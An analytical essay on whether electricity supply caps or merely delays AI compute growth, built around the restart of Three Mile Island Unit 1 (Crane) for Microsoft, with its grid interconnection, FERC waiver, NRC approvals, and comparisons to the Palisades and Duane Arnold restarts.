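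Solar panels with batteries are another fast option, since both are mass-produced and quick to install. In Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*, Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under President Biden, called them the only way to meet the country's goals for growth in electricity demand. But batteries run down after a few hours, so a data centre that must run through several cloudy days also needs gas or grid power as backup.

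Spreading a training run over linked sites means that no single location has to supply all the electricity, though the total does not fall. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the simplest method as dividing each batch of training data among several sites. Each site calculates how the model should change in response to its share, and the sites combine their results before updating the model.

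### Price, delay and cap in a forecast

Instead of cutting computing off at a ceiling, a forecaster who holds this view raises its cost or moves its start date.

The price of electricity has very little effect on how much computing a company can buy. At $50 per MWh, electricity for the 835 MW site costs $350 million a year, about 6% of the combined cost of power and equipment. Doubling the price raises that combined cost by 6%, so a company with a fixed budget can afford about 6% less computing. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, that growth makes up the loss in 24 days. HEC Paris describes a similar model for the whole country, in which data centres pay about $85 billion a year for electricity in 2035 and the national effect is modest.

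Delay matters more than cost. Suppose AI computing capacity is 1 unit in 2026 and would grow 2.5-fold a year without constraints. The table compares that path with a single one-year delay, a delay that grows by three months every year, and a permanent cap at the level unconstrained growth reaches in 2028.

| Year | No limit | One-year delay | Three more months' delay each year | Permanent cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
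| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | 16 | 6.3 | 8 | 6.3 |
| 2030 | 39 | 16 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 2031 | 98 | 39 | 31 | 6.3 |

After a one-year delay, capacity is always 60% lower than it would have been, but it grows as fast as before and eventually reaches every level. The cap has no effect until 2028, but by 2031 it leaves capacity at 6% of what it would have been without a limit. If the wait gets three months longer each year, annual growth falls from 2.5-fold to about twofold. Capacity in 2030 is then the same as under the single delay, and lower in later years. Anyone who forecasts a delay should therefore specify whether it is a single delay or one that keeps growing.

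In the table, growth up to 2028 is identical with and without the cap, so years of rapid growth cannot prove that no cap lies ahead. Horton (2026), who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, makes this point about the next decade in *AI is going to run out of power*. If American AI grows from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and continues at that pace, it will need 500 GW in 2035, which over a year is more electricity than all American customers now buy. On-site gas and flexible demand might cover tens of gigawatts, but nobody has shown that they could cover hundreds. Horton argues that AI companies would have to invest much more in energy now to meet that demand. The view that power sets no ceiling is much better supported for 2030 than for 2035.

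### Has power already slowed growth?

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. Someone who believes electricity sets a ceiling could take this slowdown as the first sign of it.

The timing of the slowdown does not fit a power shortage well. Sales surged in 2023 because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that growth could hardly have lasted with or without more power. If power were limiting growth more each year, growth should have kept falling. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

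OpenAI, one of the largest users, does not seem to have run short of power either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster, about fourfold a year, because its hardware also became more efficient.

Other inputs were scarce too. In March 2026 Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, as bottlenecks in AI chip production during 2025. Both limit the number of chips regardless of how much power is available. Money may also become scarce. In June Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep up the pace.

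Chip sales are an imperfect test, since a sold chip can sit in a warehouse waiting for electricity. Construction data would be better, but the accounts conflict. According to Kennedy, nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellations because of power equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider such headlines often overblown and expect 21 GW of new capacity this year. Kennedy's figure also combines delays, which support the view that electricity sets no ceiling, with cancellations, which may count against it. Power has probably delayed particular sites, but the evidence that it has slowed the whole industry is weak.

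### Lovins's doubts about demand

Lovins objects to both sides because he thinks the demand forecasts are inflated, so the United States may build far more power plants than AI will ever use. He recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Investors built hundreds of unneeded power plants, and in 2024 data centres used 4.5% of the nation's electricity.

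He found the same pattern in requests for power. By February 2025 the Texas grid operator had received requests to serve 99 GW of new demand, including 41 GW from data centres, when the state's record peak demand from all customers was 85.5 GW. He argued that many of these projects will never be built. He also cited technical efficiency, which he said roughly quadruples every year.

Demand since then suggests Lovins was partly right, as the most extreme forecasts do look inflated. He singled out a McKinsey forecast that data centres' worldwide electricity consumption would rise by 441% between 2023 and 2030. The IEA now projects consumption of 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 180% more than his figure for 2023, an average of 41 GW.

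Lovins underestimated AI's own electricity use. He put it at 3.3 GW in 2023 and at 11% of data centres' consumption in 2025, which is about 6 GW on average if applied to the IEA's total for that year. Elsewhere in the same paper he gives AI about a quarter, which would be 14 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full power. Not all of them run at full power, and many had only just been sold, but average use of even a third of that capacity would be well above 6 GW. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and more customers have outweighed the savings from efficiency.

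Lovins's warning about who pays if demand falls short still applies. He wants state regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance, so that other customers do not pay for plants that nobody needs. Microsoft's contract already does something similar for Unit 1, since the company has to pay even if its data centres need less electricity than expected.

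## What the restart shows about how fast power can be added

Much of the dispute over electricity is about how fast new supply arrives once a buyer is ready to pay for it. The restart of Unit 1 has had advantages few projects have: a buyer from the first day, an existing reactor, and backing from the state and federal governments. After two years, work on the reactor is ahead of schedule, but the transmission lines needed to carry all its power are not due until years after it starts.

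### The schedule and the power lines

Constellation first aimed to restart the reactor in 2028. In early 2025 PJM opened a one-time fast track for power plants that were almost ready to build and would help at peak demand, and on 2 May it chose Crane and 50 other projects. This let Crane join a group of applications that PJM was about to study, which saved an estimated 14 months. World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart* reported that Constellation had moved its target to 2027.

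Ordinary applicants in the same group waited much longer than Crane. According to GridLab's *PJM's Queue "Progress" Is Actually a 25 GW Indictment*, they applied in 2020 and 2021 but didn't receive the results of PJM's second study until June 2026, by which time 255 of the 533 projects had withdrawn. Crane applied in March 2025 and should have its connection agreement by early 2027.

PJM's first study of Crane, released at the end of October 2025, modelled the grid with all the group's projects running. It found that Crane would help overload ten pieces of transmission equipment, seven of them on the 500-kilovolt network that moves power over long distances. Fixing the overloads depended on 70 upgrades, according to PJM's *Motion to Intervene and Comments* (2026). PJM had already planned these for other reasons, and they included hundreds of miles of new lines as far away as southern Virginia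 and West Virginia. Constellation's *Request for Prospective, Limited Waiver* (2026) gives December 2030 as the latest completion date and says that more than half the upgrades were already delayed, 21 of them by three years or more. In March 2026 a Constellation executive told Reuters that some would take until 2031, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*.

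The reactor should be working about three years after the contract with Microsoft, and the last of the power lines should be finished more than six years after it. That ratio is close to the IEA's estimate that a high-voltage line takes about twice as long to build as a data centre.

### Starting the reactor and delivering its power

Constellation can start the reactor without the missing lines, but they may limit how much power it can send out. A plant in PJM needs capacity interconnection rights, which entitle it to deliver a stated number of megawatts to the grid and allow PJM to count on that power when demand peaks. Until every upgrade on Crane's list is finished, PJM will decide each year whether the grid can take all, part or none of the reactor's output.

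Constellation argued that this uncertainty is a particular problem for a reactor. Running below full power for long periods can cause vibration and wear, and the operator has to order fuel and plan refuelling stops well in advance. At $325 per megawatt-day, the price cap proposed for PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction, 760 MW of capacity would earn about $90 million a year. It is not clear from the published terms whether Constellation or Microsoft would bear the loss if Crane could not sell that capacity.

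On 31 March 2026 Constellation asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the country's wholesale power markets, to waive some of PJM's rules. Constellation wanted to transfer 760 MW of rights to Crane from Units 3 and 4 at its Eddystone plant near Philadelphia, which burn oil and gas and are about 50 years old.

Eddystone is about 100 miles from Crane, but electricity spreads across many lines, so distant plants can load the same one. Constellation's filing illustrates this with an old plant and a new plant of equal size. Each puts 400 MW on line A, and the new plant also puts 400 MW on line C. If the new plant takes over the old one's rights, PJM stops holding it responsible for the overload on line A, because the load there is no greater than before, but line C still needs an upgrade.

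Constellation's modelling predicts that the transfer and some updates to PJM's data would clear all seven overloads on the 500-kilovolt network and take at least 30 upgrades off Crane's list. Three overloads on smaller lines would remain. Constellation is spending about $100 million to speed up the rebuilding of one line, and expects a project due in June 2027 to fix the second overload. In March it was still looking for a solution to the third. PJM had not reviewed this modelling and insisted that the decision would rest on its own studies.

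FERC approved the request on 1 June 2026 but found only that the transfer "may reduce or eliminate" the upgrades on which Crane depends, Utility Dive reported. Militello's *Cycle Schedule Update* (2026) reports that PJM's final study began on 8 July, and Modo Energy's *PJM's interconnection queue* puts the next decision point in January 2027. Even if the result is good, some uncertainty will remain, because PJM's models assume the grid of 2028 and Crane will need one of the yearly studies for any power it delivers before June of that year.

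The restart would have gone ahead even if FERC had refused Constellation's waiver request, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). The episode fits the view that electricity delays AI scaling better than the view that electricity limits how far it can go, but it also weakens the claim that money can shorten the delays. Constellation could pay to have one nearby line rebuilt sooner. For the large lines in other states, it needed a regulator to waive the rules, and it happened to own an old plant with the right grid connection.

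### What the nuclear regulator still has to approve

When Unit 1 closed, its owner certified to the NRC that the reactor had shut down for good and that its fuel had been removed. After that, the licence did not allow anyone to run it. American rules contain no procedure for reversing this step, although the NRC said in 2021 that nothing prohibits it. Moore, who leads Constellation's licensing work for the restart, describes in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* how the company assembled a procedure from existing ones. Constellation asked for an exemption that would let it withdraw the certifications, and for three licence amendments to restore the operating rules, the emergency plan and the security plan.

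A letter from Ballard, an NRC project manager, confirms that the agency has already lifted a restriction that limited the site to used fuel. In September 2026 the NRC found that the restart would have no significant environmental effect. The exemption and the three amendments were still awaiting approval then, according to World Nuclear News. In its March filing, Constellation expected the nuclear approvals in early 2027. The steps before the company may load fuel include inspections and an emergency exercise planned for February 2027, according to Moore. If the exercise goes ahead on time, the target of the second half of 2027 leaves four to ten months to finish the approvals, load the fuel, test the plant and connect it.

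Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, considers restarts risky. In Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), he says that most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, while climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He accepts that owners could make the closed plants safe if they met the right standard and paid for it, but says they are not doing so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted him warning that the country was taking ageing reactors into "uncharted territory".

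In the same Inquirer article, Dominguez replied to concerns about age by saying that operators have replaced most components apart from the reactor vessels and the cement. At Crane, a 2024 inspection of the replacement steam generators found nothing abnormal, according to Moore. The NRC has set up a panel to coordinate its inspections and confirm that the plant meets its requirements.

This reply answers concerns about the plant's age better than concerns about weather. Replacing parts does not change the size of flood that a plant on a river island can withstand, and Moore describes the new emergency and security plans as mainly a return to those in force when the plant closed. Constellation must, however, restore the backup measures that the NRC required after the Fukushima accident, which cover disasters worse than the plant's designers assumed. Lyman disputes that those requirements are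 strict enough, and an inspection cannot settle this because it only checks whether the plant meets them.

### How much supply the contract adds

All of Unit 1's electricity is additional supply, since nobody would have generated it without Microsoft's contract, but its contribution at peak demand is harder to judge. PJM's study counts 803 MW of Unit 1's output as capacity, and Unit 1 is taking over rights to 760 MW from the two Eddystone units. The gain is only about 43 MW compared with a grid where Eddystone's capacity still counted. But Constellation had announced the closure of the Eddystone units in December 2023, more than nine months before the Microsoft deal, so without the restart the region would have lost their 760 MW and not gained Unit 1's 803 MW.

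But the day before the units were due to shut in May 2025, the US energy secretary ordered Constellation to keep them available, citing a shortage of generation. He has since renewed the order several times, and the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-24* again declares an emergency in the region. These orders bar the units from counting as capacity, which left their rights unused and made the transfer possible. Both plants can now run, but only Crane will have reserved room on the lines at peak times.

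Crane is a large addition by PJM's recent standards. The grid operator connected about 2.1 GW of new generation in all of 2025, nearly all of it solar, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. After the discounts PJM applies to each type of plant for peak demand, those projects provide about 307 MW of dependable capacity and Crane about 763 MW, two and a half times as much. Obstacles other than grid studies also slow construction. PJM had approved over 46 GW of other projects that were still unbuilt, and it told the American Public Power Association that many faced problems with permits, supply chains or their finances.

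Contracts with plants that are already running add much less power. In the second quarter of 2026, Constellation signed long-term contracts for about 920 MW of nuclear power, of which only 30 MW will be new, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). The new power comes from an upgrade at the Dresden plant in Illinois for Walmart. Such contracts can still preserve supply if a plant would otherwise close, as Unit 1 did in 2019, but few reactors are likely to be at risk of closing at today's prices.

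Dominguez defends these deals on grounds of speed. In August he told investors that existing plants would be the "bedrock" of the early build-out, and that if every data centre had to wait for a new power plant, "we might as well hand over the keys to China". His argument is reasonable where the grid has power to spare for most of the year, but weaker in PJM, whose 2027/28 auction was the first that failed to buy enough capacity to meet its reliability standard. Constellation may have recognised the problem. In November it began offering contracts that pair existing nuclear output with new batteries, new generation and customers who agree to cut their use, according to *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026).

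### The effect on other customers

Critics object that ordinary customers pay for the AI build-out. Prices in PJM's markets depend on total demand, so a new data centre can raise bills for households that never use it. Ostrovsky reports the market monitor's estimate that data centres caused up to 19 percentage points of the rise in wholesale prices in the year to early 2026.

A new data centre in Virginia adds the same demand, and so raises these prices, whether its owner has a contract with a reactor or buys at the market price. The contract matters to other customers only if it changes supply or demand. Crane's extra supply leaves them better off if Microsoft would have built its data centres anyway, but if the contract encouraged Microsoft to build more, the extra demand could use up that supply.

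Crane may not lower capacity prices much in either case. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm that Utility Dive quoted in April, expected the 2028/29 auction to reach the proposed price cap even with 760 MW from Crane. When a market is that short of capacity, one more plant makes blackouts less likely but does not lower the price.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, also opposed the Eddystone transfer itself. It argued that the change could invalidate earlier studies and shift upgrade costs to other developers, and that Constellation was seeking relief from its own business decisions. Constellation replied that Crane shared almost no upgrade costs with other projects, and FERC agreed that the transfer would not harm third parties. Still, if Eddystone had closed on schedule, its rights would have lapsed on 31 May 2026, which PJM says would have freed 760 MW. Constellation's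 modelling found that giving up the rights would have spread the benefit too thinly to clear any of Crane's overloads, but that does not rule out some benefit to other projects.

### Whether other plants can follow

The three American restarts total 2.25 GW and have up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. Their combined capacity is less than half the on-site power that Microsoft signed for in the first nine months of 2026. According to the Associated Press, no commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began. The closest American precedent is Browns Ferry in Alabama, which shut in 1985 and restarted its last reactor in 2007. But according to Scientific American, its owner had never declared a permanent shutdown, as the owners of Palisades and Three Mile Island had.

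| Reactor | Capacity | Closed | Earlier target | Latest published target | Technology buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | 2028 | Second half of 2027 | Microsoft |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Early 2026 | Early 2027, set before fuel loading paused | None |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | About 610 MW | 2020 | None found | Early 2029 | Google |

The restart at Palisades is the furthest along, and it gives reason for caution about Crane's date. In December 2025 it was on track for early 2026, according to BTPM's *AI is bringing old nuclear plants out of retirement* (2025). Equipment and safety problems then delayed it, according to Arney's *Refueling paused at Palisades nuclear power plant* (2026). By the time the plant's owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026, the target had moved to early 2027, according to Symonds's *Holtec begins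 refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Loading stopped when a fuel assembly, one of the bundles of rods that make up the core, tilted after the handling machine had released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it.

All 204 fuel assemblies at Palisades are now in place. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that Holtec had closed the reactor and declared it in cold shutdown, meaning that the coolant is below 93°C and at atmospheric pressure. Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the coolant, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Three months after fuel loading began, the plant had produced no power. If Crane takes as long and its approvals slip to mid-2027, little of that year will be left by the time it produces power.

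Like Crane, Duane Arnold needs a federal waiver and grid access that was intended for something else. Newsio's *An Iowa nuclear plant is the next contender to restart* (2025) reported that the plant's owner, NextEra, had divided the old connection among several planned solar farms and is now taking it back for the reactor. If those solar farms cannot find another connection, the net gain in power will be smaller than the reactor's output. Google has agreed to buy power from the plant for 25 years, and Three Mile Island Alert's *Another nuclear zombie to restart* gives early 2029 as the expected restart date. NextEra's chief executive calls restarts "unicorn-type opportunities", and Constellation told FERC that the circumstances behind its waiver for Crane were highly unlikely to recur.

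Upgrades that let existing reactors produce more power, called uprates, could add more capacity than another restart would. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW, slightly more than Crane will provide. If all the money goes into the upgrades, they cost about $4.8 million per megawatt, two and a half times the restart's cost per megawatt. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres can still easily afford that. The plants already have staff, licences and grid connections, although the extra output may require grid upgrades.

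New reactors are further off. In November 2026 the NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, and its first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled one. A permit only allows construction to start, so these projects are unlikely to supply much power before the 2030s. Constellation's Dominguez said in August that no investment was imminent when asked about new reactors in New York, where the state government wants them.
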